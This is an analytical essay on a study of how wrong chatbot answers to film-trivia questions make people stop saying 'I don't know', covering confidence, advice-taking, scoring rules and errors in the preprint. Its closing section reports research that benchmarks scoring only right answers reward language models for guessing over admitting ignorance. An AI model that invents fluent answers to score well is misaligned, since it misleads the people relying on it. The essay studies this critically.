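Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong and did not measure whether people declined to answer. Their participants had little reason to decline. Even in the third experiment, they lost no money for a wrong answer, so anyone who wanted to earn money should have guessed. Marcoccia and colleagues counted "I don't know" separately, and in the groups with stakes they made it the better choice for anyone whose answer was probably wrong.

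They also used questions that require a different kind of caution. A person who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and find the mistake, but nobody can work out what pet Asenath has by reasoning. Someone who hasn't seen the film and has only a chatbot's answer must decide whether to trust it or admit ignorance. Shaw and Nave therefore tested whether people check answers they are able to check, while the July study tested whether people hold back from answering when they can't check.

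The trade-off is that the July study shows only how much people lose from bad advice, because its participants nearly always got bad advice. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot right half the time, so they could also show how much people gain from good advice.

### Other evidence that help inflates confidence

If a fluent answer makes people too sure of themselves, the effect should appear outside film trivia. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test. Participants had to ask ChatGPT at least one question about each problem. They averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than people who worked without AI in an earlier study, but they overestimated their scores by four points.

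A second experiment with 452 people produced the same result, even though participants could earn money for judging their performance accurately. This time the researchers recruited their own comparison group without AI. In most research of this kind, the weakest performers overrate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. The effect disappeared among participants who used ChatGPT. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account from a research institute in Helsinki, adds that most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and often just pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

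These results support the idea that people who work with AI lose track of how well they are doing. They also show that people can be overconfident even when they get more problems right. But people tend to overrate themselves without AI too, so not all of the four-point overestimate is due to ChatGPT.

The event-planning experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* give weaker support. In the first, 200 people could choose whether to see an AI's suggestions, and those who declined them gained more confidence in themselves. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the suggestions. They concluded that advice raises people's confidence in themselves, but on average it made no difference. Their conclusion rests on a small statistical interaction (*p* = .042), in which people's confidence after planning depended a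 little less on their confidence beforehand if they had seen the advice. This implies that advice slightly raised the confidence of people who started out unsure and slightly lowered it for people who started out confident. When participants planned a final event alone, those who had seen advice earlier were no more confident than the others.

Another result from the same experiments fits the July researchers' account better. The researchers had secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans. In the second experiment, people who saw a plan supplied 18% of the missing steps, while people who planned without help supplied 25%. Most people missed most of the steps either way, but seeing a plan that looked finished seems to have made them a little less likely to ask what was missing.

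Marcoccia and colleagues cite Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), who found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. A common explanation is that people mistake outside knowledge for their own, as when one partner in a couple feels well informed about the family's finances because the other does the accounts. Marcoccia and colleagues think the risk of overconfidence is greater with a chatbot because it gives a single answer, whereas a search may turn up sources that disagree, which gives people a reason to stop and think.

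Their confidence question doesn't quite measure this confusion, though, because they asked participants how confident they were about "your answer", not how much they knew about the film. A woman who typed "monkey" because the chatbot had supplied it could rate her confidence at 80 because she trusted the chatbot, while knowing that she had never heard of Asenath. The high ratings in Study 2 therefore don't show that people thought the knowledge was their own.

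### The usual neglect of advice

Marcoccia and colleagues find this deference all the more striking because people usually pay too little attention to advice. They cite a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), who reported that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, and a friend guesses 500. If she has no reason to think that either of them is the better judge, she should take the average, 350. The typical person would move to about 300. Researchers express this as the weight a person gives to advice:

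weight = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess) = (300 − 200) / (500 − 200) = 1/3

A weight of zero means ignoring the friend, and a weight of one means adopting her guess completely. This habit of favouring their own opinion makes people less accurate when the advice is good but protects them when it is bad, and that protection seems to have failed in the July study.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the woman with the jar already has a guess of her own. In Study 3, people with neither AI nor stakes declined to answer or answered wrongly on 72% of the questions, so most participants had little knowledge to weigh against the AI's suggestion. When the possible answers are a cat and a monkey, people also can't move a third of the way from one to the other, so they have to choose one or neither. A closer comparison would give people film questions and an answer from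 a human stranger, and count how often they still said "I don't know". If the stranger had the same effect as the chatbot, the July results would show an effect of advice in general, not of AI in particular.

### Three possible mechanisms

The July researchers do not determine why having an answer available has such a large effect. They name three possible explanations, which could work together.

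One possible explanation is that a fluent, detailed answer blocks the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make a person pause. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research showing that people treat text that is easy to process as more likely to be true, and a mock-trial study in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible. These shortcuts usually work, because people who speak clearly and confidently often know what they are talking about. They fail with a language model that describes an imaginary monkey as fluently as a real cat. But all the AI answers in the July study were fluent, so the researchers could not compare them with less fluent ones. They could test this explanation by showing some participants only the word "monkey" and others the full description.

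Having an answer available may also make it feel less risky to commit. Someone who repeats a chatbot's mistake can blame the chatbot, and so may feel less foolish than someone who made up a wrong answer. Copying also takes less effort than searching one's memory. Participants held back more when mistakes cost money, at least in Studies 3 and 4, which fits this explanation. But people who trusted the chatbot, or were swayed by its fluency, might also have reconsidered the answer when money was at stake.

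The remaining possibility is that people answered because they trusted the AI to be probably right. The best evidence for this comes from Shaw and Nave, who found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. People who enjoy thinking hard, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were better at resisting it. These are correlations, and trusting people may differ from others in many ways. Researchers could test this directly by telling some participants beforehand that the AI usually gets film details wrong. If those participants went back to saying "I don't know", trust would explain much of the effect. It would also mean that people using the AI had still asked themselves whether they had a good enough answer, but had overestimated the AI.

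## The case that people reasonably trusted the AI

People can overestimate an adviser and still care whether they know the answer. A traveller who follows a station's departure board to platform 4 has acted sensibly, even if the board is wrong that day. Participants in the July study may have been in a similar position. They used a kind of source that is usually right, and nobody had warned them about it.

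Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI advice is usually rational. To rule out rational trust as an explanation, they used advice that was nearly always wrong. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person could have known at the time, and participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model was likely to get wrong. If anything, people who see help offered beside every question will tend to assume it is useful.

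### What participants had reason to expect

Participants never learned which model they were using or whether their answers were right, so they had to judge the AI by their experience of other chatbots. The paper's supplement reproduces answers from three leading chatbots, which gives some idea of how well the ones participants knew would have done. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six questions right by the researchers' own list of acceptable answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three, for a total of 13 out of 18, or 72%. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong.

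The saved answers in the experiments were far worse. Only one of the 18, the green turtle, was right. For the football kit, the researchers also accepted "white", so a participant could score by shortening the saved answer, "white with dark blue trim". Someone who copied the AI every time could therefore expect to get between 6% and 11% of the questions right.

Eighteen answers are a small sample, and some participants may have been used to weaker chatbots. Still, a person who expected the AI to get most of these questions right would have been correct about ChatGPT and Gemini. In Study 2, the average confidence of people with the AI was between 73 and 76 out of 100, close to the three chatbots' overall accuracy of 72%. This may be a coincidence, but participants would not have seemed wildly overconfident if they had been using one of those chatbots.

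The weakest step in the argument is from trusting AI in general to trusting it on these questions. Someone who trusts a chatbot to convert ounces to grams has less reason to trust it about a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers chose details too minor to appear in much online text, and an experienced user might have suspected that a chatbot would invent them. We don't know whether participants had fair grounds for trusting AI on obscure film details, and nobody asked them how often they expected it to be right.

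### What trust was worth in cents

With 10 cents to gain or lose, answering paid on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. The table applies this to someone who has no idea of the answer and copies the AI's.

| Chance that the AI is right | Average result per question | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +6.0 cents | +36 cents |
| 60% | +2.0 cents | +12 cents |
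| 50% | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| 9% | −8.2 cents | −49 cents |

A woman who has never heard of Asenath and believes the AI is 80% reliable would expect to give up 6 cents on average each time she types "I don't know" instead of copying its answer. If the AI is really only 9% reliable, she loses about 8 cents on average by copying it. Her reasoning is the same in both cases, but whether she makes or loses money depends on the AI's actual reliability, which she can't see.

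The widely reported fall from 44% to 3% comes from groups without stakes. People in those groups lost nothing by copying even a very doubtful answer, so the fall is as consistent with reasonable trust as with carelessness. The groups with stakes are a harder test of whether that trust was reasonable, and people with the AI rarely suspended judgment in those groups either.

Participants could have become more suspicious if they caught the AI making mistakes. Suppose a man starts out 90% sure that he has a good AI, which is right 80% of the time, and gives a 10% chance to its being a bad one, which is right 9% of the time. He remembers that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears red and white, and the AI's answer is blue. A bad AI would make such a mistake much more often than a good one, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that his AI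 is a good one falls to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.91) = 0.66

The chance that its next answer is right is then

0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.09 = 0.56

This is still above one half, so he should keep copying the AI when he has no answer of his own. If he catches a second mistake, the chance drops to about 31%, and he should stop. The starting figures are invented, but the example shows that a sensible person needn't give up on an adviser after one error. People working alone got fewer than two of the six questions right on average, partly by guessing, so many participants with the AI probably never caught a second mistake.

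The researchers can point to evidence that people doubted the AI. If everyone had thought it was 80% reliable, the money at stake would have given them a reason to consult it at every opportunity, since asking was free and they could ignore the reply. Instead, people asked for advice less often when mistakes cost them money. Some evidently preferred their own memory or another source.

But their doubts can't have been very strong or widespread, because people with money at stake still asked the AI about most of the questions. A person can also have doubts and still be right to follow the advice, since someone who thinks the AI is only 60% reliable expects to gain 2 cents by copying it and nothing by declining to answer.

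### How sure people are and how sure they need to be

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, offered a way to separate the two readings. In their model, a person who hears a question first finds the best answer they can. They then estimate the chance that it is right, which the two psychologists call monitoring. Finally, they compare this estimate with their threshold for answering, which is called control. If *a* is the estimated chance and *t* is the threshold, the rule is

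answer if *a* ≥ *t*, otherwise say "I don't know".

People should set the threshold, *t*, higher when mistakes are more serious. Under this rule, a person may stop saying "I don't know" because *a* has risen or because *t* has fallen. Marcoccia and colleagues cite this model and propose that AI lowers *t*, while the reasonable-trust reading is that *a* has risen.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then retook the test and could skip questions. One group won a shekel for each right answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one, which is the July study's payment rule in a different currency. Another group won one shekel for each right answer but lost ten for each wrong one.

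For each student, the psychologists looked for the confidence level that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. One cut-off per student correctly sorted 92% of the decisions. The average cut-off was 61% among students who could lose one shekel, for whom the break-even point was 50%, and 84% among those who could lose ten, for whom it was 10/11, or 91%. The students became more cautious when errors cost more, though they didn't match the ideal thresholds.

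A second experiment is closer to what happened in the July study. Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a test that mixed ordinary questions with misleading ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The students' average confidence was 31% on the ordinary questions and 32% on the misleading ones, but when they had to answer everything, they got 28% of the ordinary questions right and only 12% of the misleading ones.

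When the students could skip questions, 75% of the answers they gave to ordinary questions were right, compared with 21% for misleading ones, far below the 50% they needed to break even. Their average threshold was about the same for both kinds, 68% for ordinary questions and 63% for misleading ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They were applying their usual standard to the misleading questions, but wrong answers like "Sydney" felt right to them.

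A fluent wrong answer from a chatbot could work in the same way. The person's standard doesn't change, but a made-up answer, such as the imaginary capuchin monkey, now meets it. One difference is that "Sydney" comes from the student's own memory, while the monkey comes from a chatbot whose reliability the person also has to judge.

### Applying the model to Study 2

In the groups with stakes in Study 2, average confidence was 73.5 with the AI and 37.7 without it, and the break-even point was 50. So on average, only people with the AI were confident enough to justify answering. They answered 98% of the questions, which could easily happen without any change in their threshold for answering. The baseline group, who didn't have the AI, is puzzling because they answered 79% of the questions despite their low average confidence.

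Some of the baseline group's answers must have come from people who thought they were probably wrong. Suppose that everyone in this group had refused to answer unless they were at least 50% sure. Then 79% of their ratings would have been 50 or higher, and even if all the other ratings were zero, the average would have been at least

0.79 × 50 = 39.5

The actual average was 37.7, slightly below the minimum of 39.5. But that minimum assumes nobody was ever more than 50% sure of anything they wrote. Some people surely remembered that the football team wore red and white, so others must have answered with much less confidence than the payment rule called for.

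This weakens the idea that the AI removed a healthy caution. Many people without the AI answered even when the odds were against them, so their threshold for answering was already low. (It was apparently lower than that of the Haifa students under the same payment rule, perhaps because the July researchers explained the rule only once.) When the AI raised people's confidence from 38 to 74, almost all their answers would have cleared the same low threshold.

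The AI may therefore have made people more confident without lowering their threshold. But the averages aren't enough to show this, because very different sets of ratings can have the same average. The AI group's average of 73.5 could come from ratings that were all close to 73.5, in which case every answer was above the break-even point. It could also come from half the ratings being 100 and half being 47, in which case half the answers were below the break-even point and some people may well have lowered their threshold.

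Answer-by-answer data could help settle the matter. One could compare how often people declined to answer with and without the AI on questions where they rated their confidence at about 30. If the AI lowers the threshold for answering, people who have it should decline less often at the same level of confidence. If it only raises confidence, the two rates should be similar, and the AI group should have fewer ratings that low. The July researchers collected a rating after every question and put their data online, so anyone could try this.

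The result would be rough, though, because people in the AI group with stakes said "I don't know" only about two dozen times in roughly 1,300 responses. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding whether to answer, and the rating beside an "I don't know" is ambiguous. Koriat and Goldsmith avoided this problem by having everyone write down and rate a best answer to every question, including those they later skipped. A new experiment could do the same with the AI's answers on the screen. Ideally, it would include more than six questions so that researchers could estimate a threshold for each person.

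People who overestimate the AI would benefit from learning when it fails, but those who have lowered their threshold for answering might go on answering even after learning this.

### Why conflicting advice could still raise confidence

Some evidence supports Marcoccia and colleagues' point that conflicting advice should make people less confident, even when it comes from an AI. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. Each participant talked briefly with another player, decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much the player had given in return. Participants then saw an estimate that the researchers presented as an AI's but had set above or below the participant's own prediction.

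Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, especially if they rejected it. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show that the advice caused the whole decline. But it does suggest that the premise is right, and that an "AI" label doesn't automatically make people more confident.

An important difference between the two experiments is that everyone in Soleimanof and Neufeld's had already committed to a prediction, whereas many participants in the July study had no answer for the AI to contradict. For example, a participant with no idea what pet Asenath has would not see the AI's answer of "monkey" as a conflicting view.

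Even when the AI's answer conflicted with a person's own idea, the July ratings might not have captured the effect. Suppose a woman is 20% sure that the pet is a dog, and then reads "monkey" from an AI that she thinks is 80% reliable. She becomes less sure about the dog, as the researchers would expect. But she types "monkey" and rates that answer at 80, so the researchers record a fourfold increase in her confidence.

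Salvador also reports that, among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those who were unsure moved towards the supposed AI's estimate, compared with 14% of those who were sure. They deferred mainly when they had good reason to doubt themselves. The gap was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

### The same wrong answers from a person or a web page

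Birchtree's *Validate those AI answers, people*, a blog post about the news coverage, also points out that the July study didn't compare AI advice with human advice. Its writer would like to see people read inaccurate posts by humans, to find out whether AI misleads us unusually easily or we "just trust everything we read".

Researchers could easily test whether the effect depends on the answers coming from an AI. They could keep the 18 saved answers word for word and tell some participants that they came from an AI, others from a previous participant, and others from a film website. If all three labels reduced "I don't know" answers equally, having any plausible answer available would explain the effect. If the AI label reduced them most, something about people's view of AI would be responsible, though this could still be reasonable trust. Most people would be right to trust a good chatbot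 more than a stranger who may never have seen the film.

Researchers have already tried such labels on financial advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants were randomly assigned to see advice with its true source, a false source or no source. The sources were an AI, an expert and an online community. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which people rated the same AI-written advice higher for overall quality when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread between people's ratings.

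People can be more impressed by AI-written advice when they believe a human expert gave it. This makes it slightly less likely that the July effect depends on something special about the AI label. The evidence is limited because the participants were rating advice, not deciding whether to answer a question, and because an expert is a more demanding comparison than an anonymous web page.

People also misplace their trust in other people who sound sure of themselves. Joshua Zonca, whose research the University of Milano-Bicocca publicised in July, gives the example of someone who asks two acquaintances how to invest their savings. One is a show-off who is always certain, and the other is cautious but often right. A sensible person would consider how often each is right, and whether their confidence is a sign that they are right, before choosing whom to follow.

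Zonca and colleagues tested how well people use advice in two experiments with 89 participants and seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some worse, and they also differed in how confident they were and how reliable that confidence was. Advice improved people's performance, but less than it could have, and the shortfall was largest with the best advisers. This remained true even when the researchers told participants how good they and the adviser were.

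The participants mistakenly favoured their own judgment. They seemed to think that an adviser might know more than they did in general, but not in this particular case. If people in the July study trusted the AI because chatbots are usually right, they made the opposite mistake and assumed that what was true in general also held for Asenath's pet. People could make the same mistake about a knowledgeable friend, without having stopped asking whether they had a good answer.

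### Advice that is usually right

The July researchers left open what would happen with a reliable AI, but replacing the bad AI with a good one wouldn't show whether people trusted it for good reasons or copied it without thinking. Both groups would answer nearly every question. If the AI were right 80% of the time, people in both groups would gain about 36 cents over six questions, and the behaviour that cost participants money in the July study would look sensible.

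A mixture of right and wrong answers would show whether people can tell them apart. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary questions, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.26 for misleading ones. The July researchers can't make a similar comparison for the AI's answers, since almost none of them were right. Shaw and Nave did mix right and wrong advice, but on puzzles whose answers people could check for themselves.

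Warning people that the AI is unreliable may not show whether they follow it out of trust or carelessness, because Zonca's participants made poor use of such information. A better test would begin with ten practice questions and reveal the correct answer after each. One group would see the AI get eight right, and the other would see it get only one. Both groups would then answer the same film questions, with the same saved advice and 10 cents at stake on each.

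If people in the second group said "I don't know" about as often as people without AI, misplaced trust would explain most of the July result. If they kept copying an adviser they had just watched fail nine times out of ten, and lost money as a result, their trust would be very hard to call reasonable.

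## What the scores show about lost knowledge

Participants with the AI answered more questions than the baseline group but got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some "abandoned answers they knew, or could have reached" for a wrong suggestion. The Next Web likewise reported that some participants who would have been right on their own got the answer wrong after asking the AI. An unreliable adviser does more damage in this way than if people consult it only when they have no answer of their own.

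The conclusion that people lost right answers by using the AI relies on random assignment, because no participant answered the same question both with and without it. If the groups were alike to begin with, people in the AI group would have got about 28% of the questions right on their own when nothing was at stake. They got about 9% right, so the AI must have kept them from answering some questions correctly.

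It is harder to tell whether they had known those answers. Someone in the baseline group could be right because she remembered the film, looked the answer up, or guessed well. Losing a lucky guess lowers the score without any loss of knowledge.

### Where the extra wrong answers came from

The preprint doesn't report how often people answered wrongly, but its tables contain enough to work it out. Every response was right, wrong or a suspension of judgment, so

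wrong (%) = 100 − right (%) − suspended (%).

In Study 2, without stakes, subtracting right answers and suspended judgments from 100% leaves 100 − 27.6 − 17.3 = 55.1% wrong answers in the baseline group and 100 − 10.0 − 1.4 = 88.6% among people with the AI. The increase of 33.5 percentage points is the sum of a 17.6-point drop in right answers and a 15.9-point drop in suspended judgments. The table gives the same calculation for every group with an accuracy score.

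| Study | Stakes | Wrong, no AI | Wrong, AI | Rise in wrong answers | Fall in "I don't know" | Fall in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 55.1% | 88.6% | 33.5 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| 2 | Yes | 45.5% | 80.9% | 35.4 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| 3 | No | 40.5% | 87.8% | 47.3 | 30.0 | 17.3 |
| 3 | Yes | 32.4% | 76.2% | 43.8 | 32.9 | 10.9 |
| 4 | No | 38.4% | 91.6% | 53.2 | 33.3 | 19.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 33.6% | 78.6% | 45.0 | 32.2 | 12.8 |

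When nothing was at stake, lost right answers made up slightly more than half of the rise in wrong answers in Study 2 and more than a third in Studies 3 and 4. Headlines about "I don't know" therefore left out a large part of the harm. Someone who would have correctly typed "cat" but instead types "monkey" is worse off for having seen the AI's answer, while someone who would have typed "I don't know" had no right answer to lose.

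These figures assume that the researchers scored accuracy over all six questions, not only the ones a person answered. They describe the score as the "frequency of correct answers", which could mean either, but their tables suggest all six. If they had counted only attempted questions, anyone who declined all six would have no score and would have to be left out of the analysis. Baseline groups declined about a third of the questions in Studies 3 and 4, so at least a few people probably declined every one. Yet the accuracy analyses include everyone in Studies 2 and 4, and all but one person in Study 3. If the researchers did count only attempted questions, the fall in right answers without stakes would shrink to roughly 9 to 13 points.

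The table probably understates how many right answers people lost, because it shows only the net change. The AI also gave a few right answers, such as the green turtle in *Momo*, to people who would not have answered correctly alone. In Study 4 without stakes, 27.1% of answers were right in the baseline group and 7.2% in the group with the AI. If the AI group would have got that 7.2% right anyway, they lost 19.9 points. If all of it came from the AI, they lost the full 27.1. So people with the AI lost between 73% and 100% of the right answers they would have given alone.

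### What counted as a right answer

The supplement lists the answers the coders accepted, and some are very easy to guess. Monica drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the coders accepted "a Toyota", "an old car" and even "a car". They also accepted "a cat" for Asenath's pet, and either "red" or "white" for the football kit. The turtle could be green, brown or blue, and the animal on the pirate ship could be a monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird. Only Agatha's hairstyle, a braid around her head, would be hard to guess without seeing the film.

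Two of the six questions were easy to guess, since many people would assume that somebody drives a car and most people picture turtles as green. If everyone in the baseline group had given those two answers and left the other four questions blank, the group would have scored 33%. The baseline groups without stakes scored between 27% and 28%. Guessing could therefore account for the average score, although some participants must have remembered *The Grand Budapest Hotel* or *Bend It Like Beckham*, which both reached large audiences.

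This also matters for the people with the AI. A woman who has never heard of Monica might type "a car" when working alone and be right. With the AI, she might read that Monica drives a Fiat 500, type "Fiat 500" and be wrong, although she has given the same answer with a false detail added.

The researchers don't explicitly say how they scored "Fiat 500", but the coders almost certainly marked nearly all answers that named a car wrong. All three saved answers to this question named one. If the coders had accepted them, someone who copied the AI every time would have got at least 22% of the questions right, but the AI groups without stakes scored between 7% and 10.5%.

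How much of the fall in accuracy could this one question explain? Suppose half the baseline group typed "a car" or something similar, and everyone with the AI copied a make and model. The half is an invented figure, but it would lower the AI group's accuracy by

1/2 × 1/6 = 8.3 percentage points,

which is nearly half of the 17.6-point fall in Study 2.

The coders had a reasonable case for their rule. A witness who tells the police that the robbers left in "a car" doesn't help much, but one who wrongly says it was a Fiat 500 sends them after the wrong vehicle. People can also give a vague answer to admit partial ignorance, committing only to what they are fairly sure of. Someone who swaps "a car" for "Fiat 500" has given up that caution. This fits the researchers' argument that AI makes people too ready to commit themselves, but it doesn't show someone abandoning what she knew.

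### What copying alone would score

We can also look for surviving knowledge by comparing the scores with the 6% to 11% that someone could expect from copying the AI every time. If only the green turtle counts as right, that is one saved answer in 18, or 5.6%. The figure rises to 11% if the white kit with dark blue trim also counts. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI scored within that range in all three studies. On average, they did about as well as someone who had seen none of the films and copied the AI's answers.

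The comparison is cleanest in Study 4, where everyone saw advice on every question. Suppose that people either copied the AI, and were right 5.6% of the time, or ignored it and did as well as the baseline group, who were right 27.1% of the time. To reach an average of 7.2%, they would have to ignore the AI on about 7.6% of the questions:

0.924 × 5.6 + 0.076 × 27.1 = 7.2.

That is less than one question in twelve. Real behaviour was surely less simple than this, since some people will have rejected the AI's answer and then guessed wrongly themselves. But the scores suggest that people very rarely used their own knowledge when nothing was at stake.

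When mistakes cost money, the AI groups scored between 14% and 17%, which is more than word-for-word copying could be expected to earn even if the white kit counted. The obvious explanation is that some people still had right answers in mind and used them once money was at stake. If so, they had left the knowledge unused rather than lost it, which is what the researchers mean when they say that AI changes willingness and not capacity.

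The answer key allows a less flattering explanation. A participant could get credit for the AI's "small, older-model Fiat 500" by shortening it to "an old car". Someone who trimmed every saved answer to its safest form would score on all three cars, the green turtle and the white kit, for an expected

5/18 = 27.8%,

about the same as the baseline group. People have more reason to be vague when they pay for mistakes, just as a careful forecaster says "rain in the afternoon" and not "rain at 3.15". Some of the improvement with stakes may therefore have come from people who still believed the AI but repeated less of what it had told them.

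### Six questions and one weak model

Thousands of people took part, but they all answered the same six questions. Recruiting more people makes the averages for those questions more precise but doesn't show how people would handle other questions. Each question also makes up a sixth of the score, so one unusual question, such as the one about Monica's car, can move the result by several points.

The researchers see no reason why the effect should be specific to films. They think it depends on a fluent answer being available, and they add that it held for both famous and obscure titles. However, the tables in the supplement average over all six questions, so they don't show how the effect varied from film to film. The argument that the effect extends to other subjects is also more convincing for "I don't know" than for lost knowledge. Few people have a firm memory of a cartoon cat, and a weak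 memory is easy to give up. A nurse knows the dose of a drug she gives every day much better, so she might keep her own answer if the AI gave her a wrong one.

Few of the US participants had probably seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* or *Momo*, an Italian-German production from 2001, so hardly anyone would have known the answers to the third of the test that covered these films. "A car" and "green" earned a point on these questions. If most of the lost right answers came from these two films, the AI mainly replaced good guesses with bad ones.

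Deferring to the AI lowered people's accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points in the July study, but that loss also depended on the model being bad at these particular questions. Someone who copied ChatGPT-5.5, which got five of the six right, would have scored 83%, more than 50 points above the baseline group's average.

The supplement presents the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as evidence that leading models also hallucinate, and some of those answers are wrong. ChatGPT said Monica rode a scooter, Gemini said she relied on buses and lifts, and Claude said she had a Toyota Auris. A participant who shortened Claude's answer to "a Toyota" would have been right. Claude also described the turtle's shell as purple.

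Claude's remaining miss is less clear-cut. It answered that the pirates' ship has no single figurehead because the artist changed the design from album to album, and it cited the official *Asterix* website for this. If that is true, the question has no single right answer, and the accepted list partly supports this by including both a dragon and a bird. A participant's answer of "it varies" would still have matched nothing on the list.

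One answer from each chatbot is weak evidence for ranking them. Step 3.5 Flash produced a boar, a crocodile and a wolf when different people asked about the pirate ship. But the better scores do show that AI advice does not always reduce accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues never claimed that it does, and they picked the questions to make the model fail. The Next Web's headline, that AI advice made people three times less accurate, leaves out how the questions were chosen, though the article explains it.

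### Errors in the preprint

The tables contain slips besides the two *p*-values for the main interaction in Study 2 and the sentence that reverses the accuracy result of Study 4. For the effect of stakes on people without AI in Study 2, the supplement prints *p* = .253 beside a test statistic of 1.43, which corresponds to about .15. This looks like a one-digit typing error.

For Study 3, one table gives the interaction between AI and stakes for accuracy as 6.3 points (*p* = .026), and the next gives it as 6.6 points (*p* = .018). The second figure seems to come from an earlier copy of the data, because its table lists 863 participants and the researchers say they analysed 843. A table for Study 4 lists 876 participants, which matches neither the 879 complete responses nor the 853 left after the researchers removed duplicates. The methods section also describes the AI's saved answers as "pre-registered"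 in several places where the researchers must mean "pre-recorded".

These mistakes suggest a hurried final draft. None of them changes whether a result is statistically significant, and the table for Study 4 contradicts the reversed sentence. The main effect is too large to depend on them. The smallest fall in suspending judgment, in Study 2 without stakes, is 6.8 times its standard error. In Study 3, 20 duplicate participants out of 863 could not create a gap of about 30 points, even if all of them were in the same group.

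The generous answer key doesn't undermine that result either. "I don't know" counts as suspending judgment whatever the right answer is, so changing the key wouldn't change which responses count as suspensions. The key affects only how far accuracy fell and how much of that fall reflects lost knowledge.

### What the public data could settle

The first step with the public data is to check each question separately. If correct answers fell mostly on the question about Monica's car, much of the drop would come from how the coders treated vague answers. If they also fell sharply on the question about Agatha's braid, which is hard to guess, people probably did set aside things they remembered or could have found.

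An analyst with the typed responses could also rescore them under different rules. Requiring "Toyota" for the car and both colours for the kit would remove many of the baseline group's easy points. More lenient rules would accept any car, including a Fiat. If the AI group did much worse under both sets of rules, the answer key would not be the main explanation for the gap. The responses would also show whether people with money at stake wrote vaguer answers or named the cat and the braid more often.

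The confidence ratings in Study 2 allow a more direct test, which is to count the right answers that people in the baseline group gave with a confidence of, say, 80 or more. Those are unlikely to be lucky guesses, as long as the count leaves out the answer "a car", which a person can be very sure of without having seen the film.

Suppose these confident right answers made up 18 of the group's 27.6 points. Assignment was random, so people with the AI should have known about as many answers. But they gave only 10 right answers per 100 questions, so they must have lost at least 8 that they would have given confidently without the AI. If the confident answers made up only 5 points, people with the AI could have kept all of them and lost only correct guesses.

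Even then, a confident right answer could come from a web search. The data also can't show who changed their minds, or whether wrong advice from another person would have reduced the number of right answers by as much. To find people who gave up something they knew, researchers could include the six questions in an unrelated quiz, supervised so that nobody could look anything up, and ask them again a week later with the AI's advice. They could then count how many people changed their answer from "cat" to "monkey".

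## Whether an AI that admits ignorance would help

If the AI's output had been "I don't know", nobody could have copied its invented monkey. On one view, then, the fault lies mainly with systems that produce an answer even when they don't have a good one, and people would say "I don't know" more often if chatbots declined more questions.

### Why models guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces guessing to two stages in a model's development. *Nature* published the paper in May, and three of its four authors are affiliated with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

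During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur in millions of sentences, but a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear once or never. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, the share of such facts a model invents is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

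The number of facts that appear only once in the training text is a rough guide to how many don't appear at all. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that she has missed plenty more. The fact about Asenath's cat probably appears there once or not at all. The training text repeats capital cities constantly, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later training could teach a model to decline when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most popular ones give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know." Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

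Suppose two models take a 100-question test and each can answer 60 of the questions correctly. On the other 40, one model guesses and gets 4 right, while the other declines to answer. The model that guessed scores 64 and the one that declined scores 60, although the first gave 36 wrong answers and the second gave none. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model that guessed would score 28 and the one that declined would still score 60.

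More generally, if a mistake costs *L* points, a guess pays on average when

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, guessing breaks even at a 50% chance of being right, as it does under the July study's payment rule. A three-point penalty raises the break-even chance to 75%, and a nine-point penalty raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or decline.

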